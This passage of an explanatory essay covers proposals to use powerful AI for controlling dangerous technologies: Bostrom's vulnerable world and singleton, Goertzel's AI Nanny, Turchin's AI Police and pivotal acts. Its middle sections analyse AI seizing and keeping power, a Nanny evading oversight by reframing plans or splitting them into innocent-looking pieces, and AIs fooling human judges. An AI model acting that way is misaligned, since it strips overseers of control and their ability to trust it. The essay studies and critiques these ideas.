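# Using Powerful AI to Solve High-Stakes Coordination Problems and Control Dangerous Technologies

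## Why is it so hard to control dangerous technologies by agreement?

Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and possibly advanced artificial intelligence (AI), could cause mass death or the collapse of civilization if nobody restrained their development or use. Controlling such a technology takes restraint from nearly everyone able to build it, and existing institutions often cannot secure that. This problem is older than AI. States and companies can see a disaster coming, prefer to avoid it, and still cause it. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have proposed that powerful AI could help. Some of them imagine a single AI guarding the world. Others want an AI to carry out one decisive task and then stop, or to work for human institutions as a negotiator, inspector or enforcer.

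### The restraint game

In a coordination problem, parties acting on their own incentives produce an outcome that they all like less than one they could reach together. For example, two states, A and B, might each be able to build a dangerous weapon. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
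| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by building whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose the two states now sign a treaty and send inspectors, who catch a secret weapons programme with probability p. If they do, the treaty collapses and both states go back to racing, for a payoff of 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − p) + 1p, or 5 − 4p, on average, while keeping the treaty is worth 3. Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating only when 3 is at least 5 − 4p, so the inspectors must have at least a 50% chance of catching a secret programme.

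That threshold depends on the stakes. If T is the payoff to undetected cheating, the required chance of detection is (T − 3)/(T − 1). If a secret lead brought lasting dominance, worth 21 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch nine cheats in ten. Penalties lower the threshold. With T back at 5, a punishment that leaves the exposed cheat with −5 instead of 1 reduces the required chance to one in five. Finding the weapon counts as detection only if it happens before the weapon has decided the contest.

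Even good inspection doesn't guarantee restraint. A state that holds back while its rival cheats gets 0, or 1 if it detects the cheating, while racing from the start guarantees it 1. So above the threshold, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

For an agreement to work, the parties must therefore find terms, trust what the others say about their capabilities and plans, verify compliance, and enforce the deal against a breach. The game above skips the search for terms by offering only one treaty. Real negotiators can draw up an arms or environmental treaty in many ways, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must bargain over which version to adopt before they face an enforcement problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two stages can conflict,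 because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will bind for decades. On trust, Fearon has also argued that leaders often go to war, even when a less damaging settlement exists, because they cannot share information credibly or commit themselves reliably. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, takes up this point in its guide *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*.

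AI might help with each of the four problems. A negotiation tool could simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of possible deals before proposing terms. To build trust, software that reveals one agreed fact and nothing else could let a state show, without opening its files, that it is not building a particular weapon. An AI inspector that belongs to neither side could verify compliance. An AI system could also enforce the agreement by applying an agreed penalty promptly, which would make it harder for the parties to ignore an awkward breach. 80,000 Hours describes tools for the first three problems but not for enforcement, and counts only a handful of projects building such tools.

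### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons show how badly states can fail to control a dangerous technology by agreement, even when nobody disputes the danger. Both Cold War superpowers lived for decades with the threat of annihilation, yet their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and long negotiation produced only limited disarmament. The physics of nuclear weapons made control easier in one respect, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, so only nine states have a bomb.

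In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) pictures possible inventions as balls in an urn. People have so far drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some gray ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but if someone did, we know of no way to un-invent the technology.

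Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment is central to the argument. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough to make a bomb. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. It could confiscate glass, but broken panes would lie around for years. Meanwhile, an extortionist, a nihilist or someone merely curious would use the recipe. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live among informers and police raids, while in the pessimistic version order breaks down altogether.

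The hypothesis itself is a conditional. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
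- Limited global governance. No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are in play.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" also has a threshold. It means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu, though still well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he is asking what would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies.

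The urn could hold several kinds of trouble, and they call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Policing of individuals, in every country |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | Binding agreement between states, or an authority above them |
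| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Agreement between states, then ordinary regulation at home |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that converts the Earth into exotic matter) | Even well-coordinated actors go ahead, because they have misjudged the risk | More caution and better risk assessment |

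What counts as "easy" in a Type-1 case depends on the damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last long. Policing would have to be close to perfect everywhere, so a Type-1 danger can become a problem between states as soon as one of them declines to watch its citizens. Policing would do little about the safe first strike, a case in which whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation. The restraint game describes this case. A government with total control of its own territory would face the same temptation to attack, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make it worse.

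### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that general protection against black balls would require both much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance, and that this is a reason to build them. Readers often take this as a recommendation, but he leaves undecided whether it outweighs the reasons against. He notes that despots could use these powers to suppress rebellion, that an intolerant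 majority could impose its views, and that a captured world government would leave no rival system to show a better way.

Bostrom's case against waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system is harder to dismiss. Such a system takes years to build, and a blogger might work out in an afternoon how to cause a catastrophe with a published laboratory result. But a system built early and kept on standby is what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and its builders would run that risk from the first day.

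### Objections

Several critics object to comparing invention to drawing balls at random from an urn. Random draws give no warning, which makes policing and governance look like the only defences left. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that technologies grow out of neighbouring technologies by testing and refinement, so researchers could map the "tech tree" and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Similarly, a good car mechanic knows which groups of parts tend to fail without being able to describe each of the tens of thousands of parts in a car. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also rejects chance as the model, but argues that new weapons usually come from improved understanding that directs a search. The absence of some catastrophic process in nature over billions of years is therefore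 weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find. He adds that how dangerous a technology is can change with the defences available, as fire is a smaller threat to a city with fire engines.

Bostrom concedes part of this. He allows that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He thinks this policy stops working where protection is much harder to invent than destruction. A map would also help anyone looking for a black ball as much as anyone avoiding one. Nielsen recounts how the weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude bomb in general terms in an interview, and a physicist who read it then worked out the design. And because a map wouldn't bind anybody, two rivals could agree exactly where the danger lies and still race towards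 it.

Another criticism is that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, find it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people do. But an individual acting alone would find it far harder than a group, and a group needs a shared ideology, few of which favor extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had such an ideology, sought biological and nuclear weapons, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge existential harm from terrorism extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small actors are becoming more destructive and had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend.

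This is a stronger argument against panic than against the hypothesis. Data on past violence could stay flat until the day somebody drew the black ball, and both assessments predate the AI systems of 2026. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves stress that biotechnology keeps lowering the skill an attacker needs. Having fewer would-be destroyers also helps less than one would expect. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and if the worst weapons need only one user, halving the number of willing users barely matters. Bostrom guesses that it would cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. The objection also applies only to Type-1 risk. People with ordinary motives and bad incentives could launch a first strike or ruin the climate without wanting a catastrophe.

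The objections to the remedy are stronger. Hanson complains that Bostrom looked for unappreciated benefits of more governance without looking equally for unappreciated harms, and warns that extreme cases make bad policy. In security studies, Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023) argues that acting for "humanity" has never been neutral, and that emergency powers taken in its name could end up with a global security elite working within existing hierarchies. Ćirković suspects that repression produces the people it is supposed to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about radicalization, but if he is right, a global panopticon would enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to police.

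Most of the available replies describe systems nobody has built. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that runs only when several independent parties consent and that shows each official only what the task requires. Nielsen asks whether engineers could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty and privacy. He is encouraged that past regimes had so little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try, but he offers no design. More modest measures are feasible, such as having a few closely monitored providers handle all DNA synthesis, but they protect only against dangerous technologies that somebody has already thought of.

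### AI as remedy and as hazard

AI could help control dangerous technologies, but it is also one of them. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions it chooses, such as running programs or sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. By late 2026 the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A superintelligence would greatly outperform the best humans in practically every field. Whether anyone could safely rely on such a system depends on its alignment, meaning that its aims and conduct match what its legitimate principals (the people or institutions entitled to direct it) intend. A misaligned system might be very good at policing a treaty but also use the power this gave it for purposes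 its principals did not intend.

Bostrom lists the race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. This race is an instance of the restraint game, with AI developers as the players and a very large T.

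## Should a single AI be made guardian of the world?

One reason to want an AI guardian is that it could protect humanity from dangerous technologies invented after it. Bostrom made this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), using the example of advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects, including weapons, molecule by molecule. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and, later, superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it could deal with nanotechnology on everyone's behalf. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the total risk.

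### The order of invention

Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of ending civilization and superintelligence a 30% chance (both numbers are invented). If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%, because a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology.

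Hurrying can add up to 14 percentage points, the difference between the two totals, to the risk from superintelligence itself. If it pushes that risk above 44%, the slower order is safer. In general, with a nanotechnology risk of n and a superintelligence risk of s, the limit on the added risk is n(1 − s). The comparison also depends on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Total risk, nanotechnology first | Total risk, superintelligence first |
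|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 44% | 30% |
| Hurrying raises the superintelligence risk to 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Waiting lowers the superintelligence risk to 10% | 28% | 30% |
| Superintelligence removes only half of the nanotechnology risk | 44% | 37% |
| Humanity can do without superintelligence for good | 20% | 30% |

Bostrom stated two of his assumptions: that superintelligence, if feasible, will probably be developed sooner or later, and that it could reduce or eliminate other existential risks. He did not estimate how much haste would reduce safety, and his conclusion depends on that. The risks from nanotechnology and superintelligence may also affect each other. Bostrom listed very powerful computers among the products of nanotechnology, and these could bring about superintelligence before anyone was ready for it, which supports his case. But institutions that had just successfully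 managed the risks of nanotechnology might handle superintelligence better.

The calculation changes if the danger from nanotechnology accumulates each year. Suppose nanotechnology already exists and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until a superintelligence removes that risk. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if the extra safety research cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30% to below about 29.3%. A field making good progress on safety could easily achieve that reduction, but it is impossible without any progress.

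In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing and likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but he counts only the interests of people who already exist. The paper leaves the 2003 question open because Bostrom put off analysing which timing would minimise existential risk.

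### The singleton

To protect everyone from nanotechnology, a superintelligence would need power over everyone who might build nanotechnology. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to defeat any attempt to keep it from its top goal. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) treats such a superintelligence as one example of a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

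A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine could be one too. A moral code could also qualify if its followers favored one another so reliably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving the rest to the world's inhabitants. All of these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. In the restraint game, for example, a singleton could prevent either state from building the weapon.

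The same power makes a bad singleton much worse than a bad state. A state that ruins its economy today may lose people to emigration or fall behind its competitors. A singleton covering the whole Earth would face neither pressure, though Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies. He also thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable, an extreme case of lock-in (a situation that nobody can practically change). He still considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

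### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea of using computers to keep the peace dates back to at least the 1960s. Parkhill (1966), in *The challenge of the computer utility*, imagined that the American and Soviet military computer systems might one day merge into a United Nations peace-control system, whose uses could include policing an arms-control agreement. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a system with far more authority of its own.

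Goertzel proposed his AI Nanny to give humanity more time before the Singularity, the upheaval futurists expect once AI far surpasses human intelligence. The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to reason across many fields as people do. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Goertzel calls it "mildly superhuman" but also suggests that it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above apes, a gap that could leave people with no say in what it does.

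The Nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. Goertzel's sketch of those goals combines mandates with inhibitions:

- A strong inhibition against changing its built-in goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- A mandate to give up its rule, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself.
- A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common goods such as food, water and housing.
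- A mandate to block any new technology that could stop it from pursuing its other goals.
- A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- A mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals.

In the 200 years before the handover, people would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about safely. Goertzel admits he picked 200 years for convenience. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity permanently.

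The case for building one rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI that would, with predictably high probability, launch a good Singularity.
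5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable.

The second and third premises anticipate much of the vulnerable world hypothesis. Hanson doubts that small actors are becoming more destructive, which counts against the second premise. Goertzel bases the first on rivalry between states, expecting that China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States gave up AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The fifth premise is a value judgment, and it is hard to reconcile with the eternal Nanny of the 2012 version.

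Even if all five hold, they show only that a Nanny would be useful and easier to build than the ideal alternative. Someone deciding whether to switch it on would also need to know whether a Nanny is less likely to end in disaster than a world without one. A system could be much easier to build than a perfect one and still be too dangerous to use. Goertzel agrees in principle that the project should be judged against the alternatives, but he doesn't estimate either risk.

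### Can anyone write down its goals?

Goertzel says that specifying the Nanny's goals is a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard is the mandate to stay open-minded, but he concedes that the Nanny might misinterpret that too and keep closed-mindedly pursuing the wrong thing.

*LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew some of the most detailed criticism of the list. A commenter using the name jimrandomh pointed out that whether humans object to an action depends largely on how it is presented, which the Nanny could control. It could also divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. For example, a Nanny trying to end a whole field of biology might close one laboratory after another for safety violations instead of announcing a ban. Some plans would be too complicated for people to judge, and after some decades of good service most people might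 trust the Nanny so much that they objected to nothing. Even if the Nanny applied the rule honestly, it would allow an action that 45% of humanity hates.

The Nanny's mandate to be open-minded also creates what jimrandomh called a security hole, because a system that accepts corrections from clever people can accept bad ones. Limiting corrections to a trusted group would help, but its members would have to stay sane and keep their values for as long as the Nanny ruled.

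A ban on self-modification doesn't keep the goals fixed in practice either, because the categories in which the Nanny understands its goals change as the world changes. "Involuntary death" is clear enough today, but it would be much less clear if people could run copies of their minds on computers, as Goertzel hopes to do, and somebody deleted one of the copies.

### Would it seek power and keep it?

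The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed AI would seek resources and resist interference, since both help with nearly any goal. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing for survival with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no such competitors. He responds to the worry that it would become a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology and needn't hold for a machine built to pursue fixed goals.

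Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, debated the same point with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser argued that evolution has nothing to do with it, because an intelligent system makes plans, and a planner has a reason to look for a way around a rule that blocks its goals. Goertzel answered that some sub-goals may be useful for a wide range of purposes, but that carefully engineered systems won't necessarily adopt them.

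Muehlhauser is more convincing than Goertzel about the Nanny, because Goertzel's own design gives it the drive for power that he doubts. The Nanny would not need to evolve this drive, since it has a mandate to suppress any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, and the plan includes keeping its superiority for 200 years.

Goertzel makes a stronger argument when he says that a machine would have no reason to swap its goals for selfish ones. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003: an agent that wants X will see that turning itself into an agent that wants Y makes X less likely. This is reassuring only if the original goal is right, because a Nanny with a subtly mistaken goal would preserve it just as steadily. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

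The handover conflicts with the Nanny's duty to block technologies that could threaten its control. A more intelligent AI is such a technology, and people would have to research and test it for years before it could take over. Carl Shulman, another commenter under Althaus's post, suggested that the Nanny should block only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That removes the contradiction but makes the Nanny the judge of its own successor. Richard Kennaway compared the 200-year limit to British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure and which Parliament still renews every year. Goertzel himself says that if the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years, one obvious option would be to launch the Nanny again. Proposals for a pivotal act, in which an AI performs one decisive task, are partly an attempt to avoid leaving an AI in control for so long.

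### Who would install it?

Goertzel grants that setting up a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now. He finds both conceivable, and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see how serious the risks are.

Creating a guardian AI by international agreement seems partly circular. Governments that could agree on a common ruler, and on what it should forbid, would already have solved a harder coordination problem than most of those they wanted it to solve, though one agreement might still be easier to reach than fifty separate treaties. History also gives little reason to hope that states will act on a warning alone. Bostrom observes that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United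 Nations, each followed a world war.

If one party builds the Nanny alone, its rivals have strong reason to stop the project before the Nanny is switched on, by force if necessary. They would also suspect the developers of hiding an override that let them control it. Goertzel suggests that developers would be afraid to include one, because anyone who suspected it existed might capture them and torture them for the password. He also suggests making the project open, international and democratic, which is a more attractive safeguard but is possible only if the parties cooperate.

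### Is a Nanny much easier to build than a friendly AI?

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Goertzel compared a Nanny with Friendly AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's goal of a vastly superhuman system that keeps human-friendly goals while repeatedly rewriting itself. Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to build such a system, but that a Nanny was "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project. He believed a concerted effort could finish it in a couple of decades.

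Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that building a safe Nanny might take most of the work of building a fully friendly AI. In the discussion under Althaus's post, Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny might be even harder, because its builders would face the usual problems and also have to make it carry out one specific wish. Goertzel had earlier heard a similar claim and found it "wholly implausible".

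He is right about one part of the work, because a Nanny that doesn't rewrite itself mostly avoids the hard problem of keeping its goals intact through many rounds of self-rewriting. But another commenter, MinibearRex, noted that a machine smarter than its makers could presumably write a second machine smarter than itself, and an inhibition against self-modification wouldn't obviously prevent that.

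Goertzel's AI Nanny must still understand what people value well enough to predict what they would oppose, and apply that understanding correctly from the first day, with the whole world under its control. Goertzel asks it to end disease and scarcity as well as to police technology. A Nanny that only policed technology would have to make fewer value judgments, but it would still have to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory when the two use the same equipment, and decide how much useful research to sacrifice for a small gain in safety.

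Goertzel's optimism also depended on a condition that matters more now than it did in 2011. He expected the first advanced AGI to have an architecture with explicitly stated goals, like OpenCog, a system he was developing. He conceded that making an AGI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented the world. The strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks that acquire their behavior through training, and their developers only partly understand their inner workings. Developers can't write a 200-year mandate directly into such a network. A Nanny is probably still easier to build than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, but the difference has shrunk since 2011 and is too small to support Goertzel's argument.

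### A Nanny made of narrow AI

Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, agrees that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the usual problems of control. He proposes using narrow AI instead, meaning systems that excel at particular tasks, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in surveillance data, but have no general intelligence. In his plan, a state first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world, and realizes that it has done so. It uses this advantage to take over, then sets up a global "AI Police" that watches for dangerous AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Finally, it either bans advanced AI or develops it slowly along some safe path.

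Turchin thinks this would most likely begin in a secret intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, which would have more money, data and access to weapons than any company. He models the scenario on British codebreaking in the Second World War. Alan Turing's machines let the Allies read German messages, and because Germany didn't switch to harder codes, the Allies could infer that it had no comparable technology. An agency that knew all its rivals' secrets could similarly locate their nuclear weapons, find the codes to disable them, and force a surrender, perhaps with little fighting. The AI Police could then use the same surveillance tools.

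He doesn't recommend any of this. He calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral because it means starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. A state that overestimated its lead could cause a world war, and the lead might last no more than a year. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but he thinks states are unlikely to create one now and that it would need an AI Police anyway.

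Using narrow AI largely removes the worry about an AI with the wrong goals, because a program that matches faces or breaks ciphers has no plan for the world and no reason to resist being switched off. But somebody still has to decide what counts as dangerous research, whom to arrest and when to give up power, and in Turchin's version those people are the officials of one intelligence agency. Power could corrupt these officials, whereas Goertzel could say of his machine that "power corrupts" describes only human beings. Turchin himself warns that corrupt officials could use the system for private profit, that a world takeover would more likely serve nationalist or sectarian aims than safety, and that a heavily centralized police system often has a blind spot at its own center.

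The plan also depends on narrow AI staying ahead of general AI, which was the trend when Turchin wrote. General-purpose agents have since become the strongest systems available, so a state seeking the best tools for a global police force would now be tempted to use the kind of AI the force was supposed to prevent. Turchin foresaw a similar problem if the plan succeeded, because a world government might fail to anticipate new dangers without more advanced AI, but developing it would raise the control problem again.

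## Could an AI end the danger with one limited act?

Goertzel's AI Nanny could go wrong at any time during a run of up to 200 years. A more modest idea is to have an AI carry out one task that leaves the world much safer, and then stop. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, which he defines as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

The very long time span excludes small improvements. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls that Yudkowsky described the phrase in 2015 as a "guarded term", one that people should resist stretching. When a project turns out to matter less than its supporters hoped, they tend to argue that it could still help indirectly. For example, an AI that only produced machine-checked proofs would advance mathematics, which can be useful for alignment research. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as pivotal, because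 many other things also contribute to mathematical progress and nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would remove the danger. Events so far support his view, since AI's successes in mathematics haven't stopped developers from racing.

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys humanity. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but the change would be too small to be pivotal.

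One of his examples of a pivotal act is an AI that builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Fifty researchers copied this way and run at 10,000 times normal speed would each get about 27 years of thinking time per day. They would still have to solve alignment, and might fail, but they would be working much faster than everyone else.

"Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes on this scale as well as successes. Researchers often needed a word for the successes alone, and by late 2021 they used "pivotal" only for those. Raemon complains that some people now apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can count if somebody has a plan for using the time, such as one that succeeds if humanity survives another six years. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Mayer (2023) complains that people misread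 the term as deploying an AGI to take over the world.

### Reasoning backward from a good future

Pivotal acts had a central place in the thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute now calls itself. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and asked at each step what would most likely have come before it:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
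2. Before that comes a stable period, in which nobody has to settle such questions in a hurry and lock in a mistake.
3. The stable period begins only when something ends the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI or a similar technology and nothing reliably stops it.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.
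6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks need.
7. The developer needs a lead long enough to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
8. To have that understanding, researchers must steer early on towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI later corrected two misreadings of this list. He said that MIRI was not planning to build an AGI and that its research concerned only the last step. He also said that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not to the amount of alignment work. In his view, developers should make the system as safe as they can and also leave out every capability the task doesn't need, because each one adds difficulty and another way to fail.

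The chain is the most likely route to success, but it may still be unlikely to work. If developers had a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, their chance of completing all five would be less than 8%. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions, which included strong secrecy, trustworthy leadership and a high priority on alignment.

A commenter under a post by Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that the plan amounts to taking over the world first and deciding what to do with it later. He preferred to work out the full theory of alignment before AGI arrives and publish it, so that whoever builds AGI first knows what to do. Bensinger replied that he could support this if AGI were more than 200 years away, but he thought it might be 8 or 25. He also expected that people would need decades of experience with real AGI systems before they could safely give one lasting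 control. Rapid progress since 2022 has strengthened Bensinger's point about time, but it also leaves less time for the steps on MIRI's list.

### Why a limited task might be easier

The system in MIRI's chain is a task-directed AI. *Task AGI*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, describes a system that follows a series of human orders and can complete each one with a limited amount of effort. A "sovereign", by contrast, acts on its own to pursue long-term goals, much as the AI Nanny would.

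Before and during the job, a task-directed AI could ask its users what they meant. Its makers could restrict its abilities to those the job needs. The job would also end, unless the AI valued ever greater certainty of having finished. The makers would have less to specify, since explaining to a machine what "cure cancer" means, including not killing the patients, is hard but probably easier than explaining everything people value. Even so, the entry suggests that limiting an AI to a task might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

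Restricting an AI's abilities is itself hard. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that developers would have to suppress, throughout the system, the drive for resources that Omohundro described. An AI can also often derive a particular skill from more general ones. Yudkowsky would prefer a system that never searches for dangerous plans to one that searches for them and is blocked by a barrier, because the barrier might fail.

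Some researchers doubt that a limited task is easier to specify. MIRI's usual test case is an order to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, on a plate. A commenter in the 2022 discussion argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in the unstated condition that nothing else should go wrong, and that an agent's overall goals might have a much shorter mathematical description. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has such a description for human beings. An AI would have to learn what people want in situations unlike any they have faced, and it would be learning from human judges it could fool.

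Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but side effects remain a problem. Another commenter imagined an AI that builds tiny machines inside a one-metre cube and ignores everything outside it. Such an AI could give off as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger suggested sealing off the cube, monitoring it for toxic waste and perhaps putting it in Antarctica. These precautions are sensible, but they require people to know in advance which side effects to look for.

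The users of a task-directed AI also face a continuing temptation because they can always give it another order, whereas the makers of a sovereign lose control of it at launch. *Task AGI* calls this temptation moral hazard and treats it as the obvious disadvantage of the design.

### The dilemma

The best-known argument about pivotal acts is in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", which concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Yudkowsky argues that an AI system too weak to do much harm, whatever its aims, is also too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. A system that could stop them would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe itself, and would be safe only if its makers had aligned it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the argument at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

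Yudkowsky uses the destruction of all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI, to illustrate how much power such an act would require. He calls the example a mild overestimate and doesn't recommend it. He uses it because he thinks people in politics won't consider any act that would work.

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI able to cause a global catastrophe, several others can too.
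2. Unless something stops them, at least one will release a misaligned system that nobody can contain.
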